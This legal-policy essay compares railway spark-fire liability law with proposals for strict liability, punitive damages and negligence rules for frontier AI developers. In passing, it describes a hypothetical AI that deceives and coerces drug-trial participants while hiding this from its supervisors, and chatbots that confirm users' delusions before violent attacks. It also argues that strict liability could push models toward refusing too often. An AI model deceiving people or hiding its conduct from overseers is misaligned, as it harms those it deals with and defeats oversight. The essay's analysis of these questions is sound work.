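Claimants were occasionally lucky. In *Twinch v Great Western Railway* (1900), two engines were pulling the train that set fire to a field of oats, and witnesses saw sparks only from the engine that lacked a newer design of smokebox. The jury found for the farmer. A year later another farmer lost with the same argument against a different company, which called better witnesses.

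### The Railway Fires Acts

By then farmers were angry enough to organise. Railway companies usually ignored their claims, and insurers often refused to cover crops within 100 yards of a line or charged heavily to do so. The farmers' allies in Parliament introduced a Bill four times between 1900 and 1905. Some members proposed making the railway disprove negligence, but a critic called this "an illusory proposal". The Bill kept liability without fault, but members narrowed it in committee, where the chairman of the Great Northern Railway was among its fiercest opponents.

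The *Railway Fires Act 1905*, which took effect in 1908, removed the defence of statutory authority for claims of up to £100 for fire damage to agricultural land and crops, including woods, orchards and fences. It excluded moorland, buildings and stacked crops. The farmer had to give written notice within seven days and send particulars within fourteen. If one company's engine caused a fire on another company's line, the farmer could sue either, but the engine's operator had to bear the cost in the end. A similar rule for AI would let a firm with spoiled stock sue either the logistics company or the developer and leave those two to divide the cost.

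The *Railway Fires Act (1905) Amendment Act 1923* allowed 21 days for the particulars and raised the limit to £200. In the Lords debate, a peer could not understand why there should be any limit when anyone else who damaged property had to pay in full (Hansard, 1923). The House also heard a warning that increasing the railways' liability would cause the Bill to fail. The limit stayed at £200 until Parliament raised it to £3,000 in 1981, and the Act still applies to steam engines on heritage lines.

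A farmer whose losses exceeded the limit could claim up to the limit without proving fault and sue in negligence for the rest. The courts read the exclusions strictly. In 1947 an Irish court held that cut grass standing in groups of four sheaves was already "stacked", so its owner could not use the Act. Negligence claims for larger losses remained unpredictable. In 1945 Mr Justice Denning held a railway negligent for not fitting a modern spark-catching smokebox, in a case concerning crops worth £4,630. The next year another judge heard similar evidence about the same device and decided that a railway could reasonably do without it in wartime.

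### Missouri and the insurable interest

American judges generally required negligence too, but state legislatures changed the rule much earlier than Parliament did. In 1837 Massachusetts made railways pay for fires unless they could show due care, and in 1840 it removed that exception. Connecticut's legislature first made the fire itself evidence of negligence, but railways could easily produce evidence of their care, which property owners were seldom equipped to rebut. In 1881 the state made railways liable without negligence.

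Missouri followed on 31 March 1887 with a statute that made every railway in the state liable for property burned by fire "communicated directly or indirectly" by its locomotives. The word "indirectly" mattered because fire can spread from one building to the next. A Massachusetts court had allowed a claim, under that state's statute, for a building that caught fire from another across the street. But in *Ryan v New York Central* (1866), New York's highest court had refused a claim for a house that caught fire from a burning woodshed.

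The Missouri statute also gave each railway an *insurable interest* in property along its line. A person can normally insure only something whose loss would cost him money, and this clause made clear that a railway could insure its neighbours' barns and houses against its own sparks. The railway did not have to list each building in the policy. The legislature put the risk on the railway and gave it a way to spread the cost.

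Just over four months later, an engine of the St. Louis and San Francisco Railway set fire to a man's house, barn and outbuildings. He won without proving negligence. The company argued that the statute was unconstitutional because it took property without due process by making a careful business pay, denied railways equal protection by singling them out, and broke the terms of the company's 1875 incorporation, which allowed it to use steam. The US Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *St. Louis and San Francisco Railway v. Mathews* (1897).

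Justice Gray began with the history of liability for fire, from *Beaulieu v Finglam* onwards, to show that liability without negligence was not new. He was more confident about this than the old cases justify, but his other reasons do not depend on it. A state, he reasoned, may regulate how people use property in order to protect others, and a company's charter does not exempt it. The statute treated all railways alike. A railway's permission to run engines was no reason to ignore its neighbour's right not to have his property burned without compensation, and even the utmost care by the railway might not protect him. When neither side is at fault, Gray wrote, a legislature may fairly put the loss on the railway, which creates the danger for its own profit, rather than on an owner with no control over the engines. Nor was the statute a punishment, since the railway paid only for the actual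 loss.

Gray's reasoning concerns what a legislature may do. It would help a state defend a statute imposing strict liability on AI developers, but it does not show that a court should impose such liability without a statute.

Colorado passed a similar law in 1874 and still has it. In June 2018, during an exceptional drought, a coal-fired tourist train allegedly started the "416 Fire", which burned about 54,000 acres. Railway workers with water had followed the train along the track, and a helicopter with a water sack had followed overhead, but such care was no defence under the statute. *A Colorado Territorial Law Rises From the Ashes* (Sandgrund, Burg and colleagues, 2023) recounts the two lawsuits that followed. Most of its writers represented residents and businesses in one of them. The state court limited the statute to property that had burned, so businesses that had lost only tourist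 trade had to sue in negligence or trespass. The federal court allowed the government to claim the cost of fighting the fire, and that case settled for about $20 million.

### Pigou, Coase and the historians

Railway sparks are a textbook example in economics of a cost that a business imposes on other people. In *The Economics of Welfare*, Arthur Cecil Pigou cited the uncompensated damage that sparks did to woods. He usually proposed that the government make businesses bear such costs.

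Ronald Coase disagreed in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), arguing that making the railway pay could be wasteful because a farmer who is sure of compensation has no reason to avoid the danger. Suppose a crop beside the line costs £80 a year to grow and sells for £100, but sparks burn it every other year. It brings in £50 a year on average, so growing it wastes £30 a year. A farmer with no right to compensation would leave the strip empty, but one who was fully compensated would make £20 a year and keep planting.

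The answer changes if the railway can prevent the fires cheaply. With a spark arrestor costing £15 a year, the crop is worth growing, and a railway facing an average of £50 a year in damages would fit one. A railway that owed no damages would fit one only if the farmer paid for it. One farmer might arrange that, but hundreds along a line probably could not. Coase imagined the railway running fewer trains. As Wilde points out, he mentioned arrestors only in passing, although they were central to the court cases.

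Coase also argued that Pigou had misunderstood why the railways could burn woods without paying. Parliament had given them the power to run trains, so government action had created the problem that Pigou wanted government to solve. The legal historian Brian Simpson replied in 1995 that judges, not Parliament, had created the defence of statutory authority, and that nobody had shown that the government deliberately decided to favour the railways. Coase answered that Parliament could have changed the rule in 1905 but chose to change very little.

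Wilde's study of the cases and debates supports part of each argument. Simpson was right about where the defence came from, but the defence alone did not free the railways from liability. Landowners could still sue in negligence, and they lost mainly because the courts came to expect so little of the railways. Coase was right about 1905, when members of Parliament with railway interests knew how useful the existing law was to the companies and worked to preserve most of it.

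It is less clear whether strict liability produced better engines. The judge in *Twinch* thought so, because railways in France and the United States had fitted the newer smokebox to "protect their own pockets". French courts made railways pay even when they had been careful, but French officials also set technical rules for engines. Many American railways used arrestors under a negligence rule, partly because they burned wood, which throws more sparks. Australian courts also held railways liable only for negligence, but treated an arrestor as the minimum precaution in a dry country. A negligence rule could therefore get arrestors onto engines if judges insisted on them.

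### Flax beside the track

Coase's farmer raises the question of how far landowners must protect themselves, which the US Supreme Court addressed in *Le Roy Fibre Company v. Chicago, Milwaukee & St. Paul Railway* (1914). The company made fibre from flax straw at a Minnesota factory opened some years after the railway arrived. It kept about 230 stacks of straw on its own land, the nearest row 70 or 75 feet from the centre of the track. On a windy day in April 1907, sparks from a passing engine set one stack alight, and the fire destroyed them all.

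The jury found that the engine driver had been careless, but that a prudent owner would not have kept straw so close to the line. Under the rule of *contributory negligence*, a claimant whose own carelessness had helped cause the harm recovered nothing, so the factory lost. The railway's lawyers warned that if the factory won, people could profit by leaving unsaleable goods beside the track to burn.

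The Supreme Court sided with the factory. Justice McKenna wrote that the rights of one man in his property "cannot be limited by the wrongs of another". Otherwise a careless railway could in effect control how its neighbours used their land, and he saw no reason why this would not extend from straw to houses and farms. An owner had to take reasonable care against the dangers of a carefully run railway, but not against those of a careless one.

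Strict liability also covers fires from carefully run trains, so it needs its own rule for how a property owner's choices affect compensation. A Massachusetts court held in 1864 that a railway did not owe less under that state's statute just because a building stood close to the track. Connecticut's 1881 statute gave nothing to owners whose own negligence had contributed to the loss. France banned new haystacks and thatched roofs within twenty metres of the line, so owners knew in advance what they had to avoid.

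If courts applied *Le Roy Fibre* to the cold stores, the 40 firms would not lose a negligence claim just because they kept their stock where a carelessly built or badly supervised agent could spoil it.

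## The case for strict liability on the developer

After 1887, a railway in Missouri had to pay for a barn that its sparks had burned, even if it had taken every precaution. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, wants a similar rule for firms that develop frontier models, the most capable AI models. Renee Henson, another legal scholar, would apply strict liability to some uses of AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, has drafted a strict-liability bill for American states to adopt.

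### The risk that careful developers leave behind

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil places frontier AI in the same category as blasting rock with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. People who do these things must pay for any resulting injuries even if they took reasonable precautions, because the activities are uncommon and stay dangerous however careful people are. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that nobody knows how to make AI systems safe at every level of capability. A developer can therefore do everything a court would call reasonable and still expose other people to serious harm.

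Under a negligence rule, outsiders harmed by an AI system bear the loss, though they never agreed to the risk. Weil (2024) points out in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that the claimant must identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury, and that courts do not count leaving the model unbuilt as such a step.

Weil also expects strict liability to produce better safety research. Negligence requires only established precautions, so a developer that has adopted them gains little in court by inventing another. A developer that pays for all the harm it causes saves money whenever a new precaution costs less than the harm it prevents. The railway cases only partly support this. British companies could win without testing better devices, but Australian courts required spark arrestors under a negligence rule.

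The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when choices about design, training and safety are hidden inside a few laboratories. It adds that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller firms, which can do little to test or repair the model. Even under strict liability, victims would have to prove that the model caused the harm, and the records that show this may be held by the same laboratories.

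### From Rylands to the abnormally dangerous activity

American courts were slow to accept *Rylands v Fletcher*, partly because many judges thought that industry needed dangerous activities and that neighbours had to put up with them. Open Casebook's *Strict Liability (For Animals and Abnormally Dangerous Activities)* reprints several opinions in which courts changed their minds, often in cases about explosives. In *Exner v Sherman Power* (1931), a federal appeals court held a company liable for an explosion of dynamite it stored for its business, although it was not at fault. The court thought the owner should bear the loss, rather than somebody "who has no relation to the explosion, other than that of injury".

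The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarises the common law in Restatements, which courts may adopt. The first Restatement of tort law, from the 1930s, imposed strict liability for "ultrahazardous" activities, defined as those that carried a risk of serious harm that even the utmost care could not eliminate and were not a matter of common usage. The Second Restatement (1977) renamed these *abnormally dangerous activities* and gave courts six factors to weigh. The Third (2010) returned to a test with two conditions.

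Maine's highest court adopted the six factors in *Dyer v. Maine Drilling & Blasting* (2009). A contractor had set off more than 100 blasts near a family's home, and part of the basement floor dropped by as much as three inches. The family's expert testified that blasting could do damage even within federal guidelines. Maine had required proof of negligence since 1950, but the court overruled its earlier cases, noting that at least 41 states had some form of strict liability for blasting. The family still had to prove that the blasts, rather than ordinary settling, had damaged the house.

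The American category is wider than what remains of *Rylands* in England because it covers injuries to people as well as to property. Oregon's courts also do not require the danger to leave the defendant's land, so a claimant there would not have to argue about whether a model that stayed on its developer's computers had "escaped".

### Koos v. Roth

In *Koos v. Roth* (1982), the Supreme Court of Oregon applied this law to a fire much like the one in *Turberville v Stamp*. Roth grew grass seed on 55 acres and burned the straw after the harvest. His crew ploughed a protective strip around the field and stood by with water tanks. A whirlwind probably carried burning material onto the neighbours' land, where the fire did $8,017 of damage. The neighbours dropped their negligence claim on appeal and still won. The judges in *Turberville*, by contrast, had said in 1697 that a careful man would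 have a good defence if a sudden wind carried his fire onto a neighbour's land.

Justice Linde reasoned that no practical degree of care can rule out a fire's spreading when somebody burns the whole surface of a large open field. The local fire chief had testified that perhaps one fire in eight escaped, and he did not blame carelessness. Linde distinguished field burning from ordinary uses of fire, which people can easily make safe.

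The seed and timber industries argued that field burning was too valuable for strict liability. Linde replied that judges had no legal way to rank the value of different activities, and that the loss was a cost of the activity whoever paid it. Someone who owned both fields might decide not to risk a fire, but the neighbour doesn't get to make that decision. Roth's burning permit did not help him, because permission to burn did not settle who should pay when a fire escaped. British railways had avoided strict liability by arguing that they had permission to operate.

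The precedent fits AI imperfectly. Linde distinguished field burning from steam locomotives because the farmer uses fire specifically to destroy something. An AI developer looks more like the railway, whose sparks were a by-product. Richardson, dissenting in the Court of Appeals in *Koos v. Roth*, called it "a leap of logic" to treat field burning like the aerial spraying of crops, for which Oregon already imposed strict liability. Legislatures can also soften strict liability. According to Oregon State University, many states, including Oregon, limit landowners' liability for fires they light to manage vegetation, if they meet certain requirements.

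### Frontier AI under the two tests

Section 520 of the Second Restatement lists these factors:

1. The activity carries a high degree of risk of some harm to other people or their property.
2. The harm is likely to be great.
3. Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk.
4. The activity is not a matter of common usage.
5. The activity is inappropriate to the place where it happens.
6. Its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

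Under section 520 of the Second Restatement of Torts, a judge weighs six factors to decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, and a claimant does not need all six. Under section 20 of the Third Restatement, the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm "even when reasonable care ...", and it must not be one of common usage.

**Risk and gravity.** Oregon's court weighs the likelihood of an accident together with its gravity, so a slight chance is enough if the accident could be lethal or highly destructive. This helps a claimant who can show that a model might help somebody build a biological weapon. But the court in *Koos* had the fire chief's estimate, whereas a court dealing with AI would have to rely on laboratory tests and experts' forecasts. Strict liability also covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. Oregon refused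 compensation for mink deaths caused by fright at the noise of blasting, because noise is not what makes explosives so dangerous. Under that rule, if a court called frontier AI abnormally dangerous because of biological weapons, the 40 firms would probably get nothing for their spoiled stock.

Most courts start by asking whether care can remove the risk. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, quotes Judge Richard Posner's view that there is no need to abandon negligence if people can avoid the hazard by being careful. She applies the six factors to software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra medical care. The software predicted what patients would cost instead of how ill they were, so it passed over Black patients who were sicker than the white patients it chose. Changing what it predicted cut the measured bias by 84%. Henson treats the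 remaining 16% as a risk that care cannot remove. But one sensible change removed most of the bias, which seems to be evidence for keeping negligence.

The case is stronger for frontier models if Weil is right that nobody can make them reliably safe. But the claimant still has to define the activity carefully. Weil describes it as training and deploying systems with "unpredictable and uncontrollable properties". In a case about leaking petrol tanks, a landowner told a federal court in Virginia that no amount of care could make decaying tanks safe. The court replied that any claimant could get strict liability by including the carelessness in the description of the activity. A developer would make the same objection to Weil's wording. The claimant would have to answer that frontier models today are normally unpredictable, whereas petrol tanks are not normally decaying.

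The Third Restatement's test also requires that the risk remain even when reasonable care is exercised "by all actors". A terrorist who uses a model to make a weapon is not taking reasonable care, so the risk of misuse may not count. The wording fits much better when a model does harm by itself, while its developer, deployer and user are all careful.

**Common usage** is the hardest factor for a claimant because more than a billion people now use AI. Washington's highest court held that supplying natural gas was a common usage because about 160 million people used gas at home, even though utility companies ran the pipelines. Linde wrote in *Koos* that a danger is not extraordinary if "nearly everyone routinely does it or expects to have it done for him".

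Advocates of strict liability can answer that using a model is common but developing one is not, since only a few companies do it. *Koos* partly supports them, because Linde did not think that frequent use by specialists made field burning common. But the public relies on AI models much as it relies on gas, whereas few people outside the seed trade relied on field burning. The advocates' argument is strongest for a model that its developer has not yet released. Henson would instead remove the common-usage factor for AI, arguing that people cannot have accepted risks they know nothing about, such as software choosing patients in hospitals.

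**Place and value.** Software has no obvious right or wrong place, and Henson would drop the place factor too. In Oregon, an appropriate place is no excuse anyway, even for spraying crops on farmland. The value factor could badly hurt the claimant's case in a state such as Maine, where courts consider it. William Prosser, who drafted the Second Restatement, said he would be "happy to throw it out", but thought courts did protect coal mines, irrigation ditches and oil wells because of their importance. The Third Restatement omits the value factor.

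### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

A legislature could settle the argument over common usage itself. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill from July, declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is an abnormally dangerous activity. The developer would be liable without fault, but only for catastrophic harm, which means any of the following:

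- the deaths of at least 100 people;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months.

Deaths and injuries also count together if one developer's models cause them within twelve months. The loss of $12 million of stock in the cold stores would normally fall far short of the threshold, so its owners would have to rely on the ordinary law. The Railway Fires Act of 1905 did the opposite, making railways strictly liable for small losses and leaving the rest of a large loss to the law of negligence.

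The bill applies to a developer that has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that develops or controls a frontier model. The threshold is in square brackets, which means each state can choose its own.

The Institute's summary of the bill applies the figure to each model, so the bill would not cover a model trained with fewer operations. But under the bill's text, once a developer has made one large training run, the bill covers all of its models that can work across at least two kinds of mental task and could cause catastrophic harm. It would not cover a developer that never made such a run, however dangerous its model.

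The bill exempts deployers, firms that build products on a model, cloud providers, universities and end users unless they belong to the same corporate group as the developer, though they can still be liable under other laws. If several frontier developers worked on the model in turn, the victim can recover full damages from any of them, and the one that pays can claim contribution from the others based on how much each caused the harm. The bill cancels any contract that makes another firm reimburse a frontier developer. A developer cannot defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own.

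A developer that releases a model's weights is liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that the model or its modified versions cause within five years of release. This rule goes further than *ignis suus*, which excused a householder when a stranger started the fire. The time limit is harder to justify, because people who have downloaded the weights can still use them after five years.

### Making near misses expensive

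The catastrophes that the bill covers are also those for which a developer is least likely to be able to pay. Bankruptcy caps what any firm loses, and nobody can sue after human extinction. Weil therefore wants courts to charge for catastrophic risk earlier, in cases where a model does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have done far worse. They would do this through *punitive damages*, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. The Weil (2024) post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the formula:

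S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- S is the punitive award to one claimant.
- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for.
- CP is the claimant's own compensation.
- CT is the total payable harm that the developer's conduct would be expected to cause.
- EP measures how far precautions against this claimant's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. It equals 1 if halving one halves the other.
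- EA is the average of that measure over all the payable harms.

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss, N, is $1 billion. If the developer can expect $100 million of payable claims, each dollar of compensation carries ten dollars of punitive damages, so a claimant with a $200,000 injury receives another $2 million. If precautions against that injury reduced the catastrophic risk only half as much as the average, the multiple would fall to five. This adjustment is meant to keep developers from focusing on preventing small, embarrassing accidents while neglecting the catastrophic risk.

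In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. If releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss would be $2 billion, and each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages.

The example makes the method look easier than it is, because it spreads the $2 billion over harm that has already happened, while the formula uses the harm expected beforehand. If the trial had a one-in-ten chance of going wrong, a developer facing a $2 billion award would expect to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The developer would expect to pay the full $2 billion only if the award were $20 billion, which might bankrupt it. Weil accepts that the scheme works badly if near misses are rare.

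Juries would also struggle to estimate N. Weil suggests testing whether a model can follow particular paths to catastrophe, and how likely it is to do so. He argues that every regulator has to make similar estimates, and that a jury is better placed because it has seen the model fail. But he also says that the accident should not raise the estimate, since the developer did not know about it when releasing the model. The failure can then do little more than show the experts which dangers to examine, so the jury's advantage is smaller than he suggests.

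Existing law is also an obstacle, because punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts dislike awards that are many times the compensation. Weil knows of no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that never happened, and he thinks legislation is the more likely route. He would also require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities.

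Henson and Weil disagree about who should bear the largest losses. Henson wants to copy the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which American nuclear operators buy insurance, share the cost of a large accident and give up their usual defences in return for a limit on their total liability. Weil objects that such a limit leaves the worst losses with the public. He thinks a limit makes sense only where regulators know how to make the technology safe, as they do for nuclear power. Ramakrishnan doubts that after-the-fact liability alone can govern frontier AI, and calls for independent checks on developers before harm occurs.

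### Objections and bills in the states

The Rhode Island General Assembly considered a different kind of strict liability in *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), which would have made developers liable "regardless of the degree of care they exercised" when an AI system did something that would be negligent, wrongful or criminal in an adult human. Markham's householder was liable for his servants in much the same way. The developer would not have been liable if a user or a firm that modified the system had intended the conduct or negligently caused it, or if the system had met the standard of care for a person doing the same job.

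In the cold-store case, a court would ask whether a careful human dispatcher could have sent the same wrong setting. If so, the developer would pay nothing. Nor would it pay if the mistake happened because the logistics company carelessly failed to spend $50,000 on limiting the agent's permissions.

Gilrein (2026), writing for the technology industry group TechNet, objected that strict liability is for inherently dangerous activities, not general-purpose technology. This objection has some force against the Rhode Island bill, which applied to AI systems of any size, but less against the Institute's, which covers only frontier developers and catastrophic harm. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) objected that a model's original developer has little or no knowledge of, or control over, how others use it. The bill partly addressed this by excusing developers when users or intermediaries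 were at fault. The objection is also weaker for closed models, which developers can monitor and switch off. Weil answers the common complaint that strict liability would suppress useful AI by arguing that governments should subsidise the benefits directly.

The House bill failed, as Castro (2026) reported in *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI*, and a Senate version had died in June 2025. A New York bill with a similar test covers only injuries to non-users from models that cost more than $100 million to train. The Assembly referred that bill to committee again on 7 January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025). In April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would do nearly the reverse. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), it would protect developers whose models cause harm on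 a scale similar to the Institute's thresholds, provided that they did not act intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A proposal by Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senate negotiators have also drafted a bill that would give AI firms a duty of care and override state AI laws, so state strict-liability laws might not survive it (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

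## The case for negligence

Most scholars of AI liability want to replace negligence with something stricter, but Ramakrishnan would keep it as the main rule for developers and fix it where it fails. A general-purpose model can write code, advise patients and carry out tasks online, so nobody can list in advance all the ways it might hurt people. He thinks a flexible duty to take reasonable care suits these models better than rules that courts developed for dynamite or defective goods.

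### Harm that other rules leave out

Negligence covers anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk of physical harm. Product liability normally requires somebody to sell or distribute a defective product commercially. *Vicarious liability* would make a developer answer for its model as an employer answers for an employee, but only while the model was acting for the developer. Ramakrishnan gives examples of carelessness that product liability would miss:

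- A developer guards a model badly, and an insider steals it and uses it to kill people.
- A developer lends a copy to a testing firm without checking the firm's staff, and a malicious employee there steals it.
- A developer publishes a model's weights with no commercial motive and without adequate tests, and the model induces a teenager to harm himself.
- A developer's staff, whose job is to watch for misuse, overlook a user who is planning an attack with a model that has no defect.

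He also imagines a developer using an unreleased model as a sales agent on message boards, where it confirms a man's psychotic delusions about his brother, whom the man then attacks. Product liability would not apply because the developer never distributed the model, but negligence would. Courts have imposed similar duties on people who hold other dangerous things. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's highest court held that a laboratory with anthrax had to guard against somebody stealing the anthrax to commit murder.

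These gaps are a good reason not to rely on product liability alone, and Weil criticizes it for them too. They are not a problem for Weil's own proposal, which would make developers strictly liable for developing a frontier model whether or not they sold it. Ramakrishnan's case against strict liability depends instead on the benefits that models bring to other people.

### The coding tutor and the university

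If developers were strictly liable for all harm, the coding tutor's developer would have to pay when a novice the tutor had taught emptied a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet, even if the developer had only released a good tutor. It would also have to pay if a university carelessly retrained the developer's model and a patient got the wrong diagnosis, even if the developer had no reason to distrust the university. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would accept either result. He adds that a developer could hardly insure against every use of a general-purpose model. California's highest court gave a similar reason in *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012) for refusing to hold the maker of a sound component liable for someone else's defective product.

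He argues more broadly that a developer earns only part of what its model is worth to society, so if it must pay for all the harm, it will hold back abilities that do more good than harm. Suppose people ask a chatbot how much of a common medicine is safe. A developer that must pay whenever people use the answer to hurt themselves will make the model refuse far too often. Under negligence, it pays only if giving the answer was unjustified.

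Weil would address this problem with subsidies. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how the model answers, because every refusal would still save the developer money. Only a subsidy for particular abilities in particular circumstances would help, and he thinks no legislature is likely to write one. This is a strong argument against a general rule of strict liability. Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence can also make developers too cautious, since trials are expensive and juries make mistakes, and he suggests judges may need to dismiss many weak claims early.

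Counting the benefits does not explain why the injured outsider should bear the losses that come with them. In *Koos v. Roth*, Linde refused to weigh the value of field burning for this reason. Ramakrishnan mostly sets aside fairness between the two parties, partly because he thinks preventing harm matters more when the risk is as large as a biological catastrophe. That reason is much weaker when the harm is a few million dollars of spoiled food.

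### A rule limited to catastrophes

The two examples do not defeat a rule like the Future of Life Institute's model bill, because an emptied wallet and a wrong diagnosis fall far below its thresholds of 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, and the bill exempts universities.

Ramakrishnan has two other objections to narrower rules. Courts have generally refused to impose strict liability on people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, rather than use them. He also expects dangerous abilities to become common as more developers acquire them, which would make the common-usage test harder to pass. But he accepts that a legislature could override both objections.

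He next asks where a legislature would draw the line between an AI that can attack a power grid by itself, one that can find flaws in sophisticated code and one that can find flaws in simple code. In his view these abilities differ only in how much risk they create, which negligence already measures. This argument works against a rule that lists dangerous abilities, but it is less effective against the Institute's bill, under which liability depends mainly on how much harm occurred.

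His argument about bankruptcy applies directly to catastrophes. Suppose a developer with $5 billion in assets has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. It can cut the chance to 1% for $10 million, to 0.5% for $50 million or to 0.1% for $200 million. The $200 million option is best for society because it prevents $3.8 billion of expected harm. Under strict liability, however, the developer can lose only its $5 billion, so its total expected cost is lowest with the $10 million option, at $60 million including $50 million of expected liability. The other two options would cost it $75 million and $205 million.

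Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to choose either of the more expensive options, because either would help persuade a jury that it was careful. His figures support this only for the $50 million option. If the jury required those precautions, the developer would take them and owe nothing. If the jury required the $200 million precautions, the developer would save money by taking the $10 million ones and risking bankruptcy. In this example, negligence improves on strict liability only if the court requires less care than society needs.

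A legislature could use different rules for different harms. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) would leave some harms to negligence and others to product liability, strict liability or special statutes. Ramakrishnan points out that negligence would still have to cover most injuries even with a strict rule for the most dangerous abilities.

### The Hand formula in the cold stores

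Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Under the *Hand formula*, a person is negligent for omitting a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution would only reduce the risk, the court compares its cost with the harm it is expected to prevent.

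In the cold-store example, the expected loss is 4% of $12 million, or $480,000 a year. The table treats the cost of each precaution as yearly.

| Precautions | Cost | Chance of spoiled stock | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 4% | $480,000 | $480,000 |
| Company limits the agent | $50,000 | 2% | $240,000 | $290,000 |
| Developer runs the test | $300,000 | 1% | $120,000 | $420,000 |
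| Both | $350,000 | 0.5% | $60,000 | $410,000 |

The logistics company is careless if it does not limit the agent's permissions, because the limits cost $50,000 and save $240,000, or $60,000 if the developer has already run its test. The developer is careless to skip its $300,000 test only if the company has set no limits, because the test then saves $360,000. If the company has set limits, the test saves only $180,000.

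The developer may not know whether its customer has set limits. If it has only this customer, the test is worth running only if the chance of that is below one in three. But if it supplies the same model to two such companies, the test saves $360,000 even when both have set limits. Because one flaw can exist in every copy of the model, a developer with more customers has to take more care.

If the company has set limits and the developer has no other customers, nobody has been careless, but there is still a 2% chance each year that the 40 firms will lose their $12 million of stock and recover nothing. The formula minimizes the total cost but does not compensate those who bear the remaining losses.

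Weil says this risk remains even when developers are careful. He also argues that negligence law cannot treat the decision to release a model as careless. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaks its duty by selling a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone. But most models are useful to most people, so *Lance* would help plaintiffs only against a very reckless release. Ramakrishnan has also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's behaviour was impossible to prevent. When Adam Raine's family sued OpenAI over the teenager's suicide, for example, the company replied that it had tested the model thoroughly.

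Juries do not usually work through the formula. Under California's standard instruction, they consider how a reasonably careful person would have acted. In a real case, the 4% figure might be unknown until an expert estimated it, and the experts would probably disagree.

### Who sets the standard

AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* warns that judges without technical expertise could shape the industry before society has settled what it expects of AI. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) partly answers this concern by noting that American courts ask what is reasonable, not merely what is common, so voluntary standards such as the AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, can already influence a negligence case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios that could have warned their crews of a storm, although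 few tugs carried them.

Developers may also argue that they could not have foreseen a model's particular mistake. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, proposes that courts ask instead whether the general kind of risk was foreseeable. Otherwise, she argues, companies that knowingly release unpredictable systems could use that unpredictability to escape liability.

Bryan Choi (*AI Malpractice*, 2024) and Chinmayi Sharma (*AI's Hippocratic Oath*, 2025) suggest holding developers to a professional standard like the one for doctors. Courts compare a doctor with other competent doctors, not with an ordinary sensible person, and often rely on the profession's customs to decide what competence requires. Choi prefers this standard over product liability because courts would examine how people built the system as well as the finished product.

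A professional standard would demand more skill than ordinary prudence. But a few firms do most of the frontier work, so they would largely set the standard for themselves. Expert witnesses might not correct this. Ramakrishnan notes that many independent testers used to work for the leading developers and depend on them for access to their models. The railway had a similar advantage over the landowner's experts in *Groom v Great Western Railway*.

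### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

An injured person may be fairly sure that a developer was careless but unable to afford to prove it. Ramakrishnan would let a jury treat a serious malfunction as enough evidence that the developer was careless. The idea extends *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", which lets a jury infer negligence from a kind of accident that rarely happens without it. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had been careful.

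He has in mind cases in which the victim is an outsider, such as a user killing his mother after a chatbot confirms his delusion that she is plotting to kill him. A complaint against OpenAI in December 2025 made similar allegations.

He suggests several ways to define a malfunction, including behaviour that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a human did it, behaviour that violates a clear expectation of safety, and behaviour that the developer specifically meant to prevent. The choice of definition would matter to the 40 firms, because a wrong temperature setting is not a crime but probably violates a clear expectation of safety. Even if the setting counted as a malfunction, the jury would have to decide whether the mistake was evidence of negligence by the developer or by the company that left the agent's permissions too wide.

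The rule in *Piggot v Eastern Counties Railway* worked similarly, and it helped landowners only until the railway companies learned to rebut it with expert witnesses. An inference of negligence gets a claimant to a jury, but the developer can still win there.

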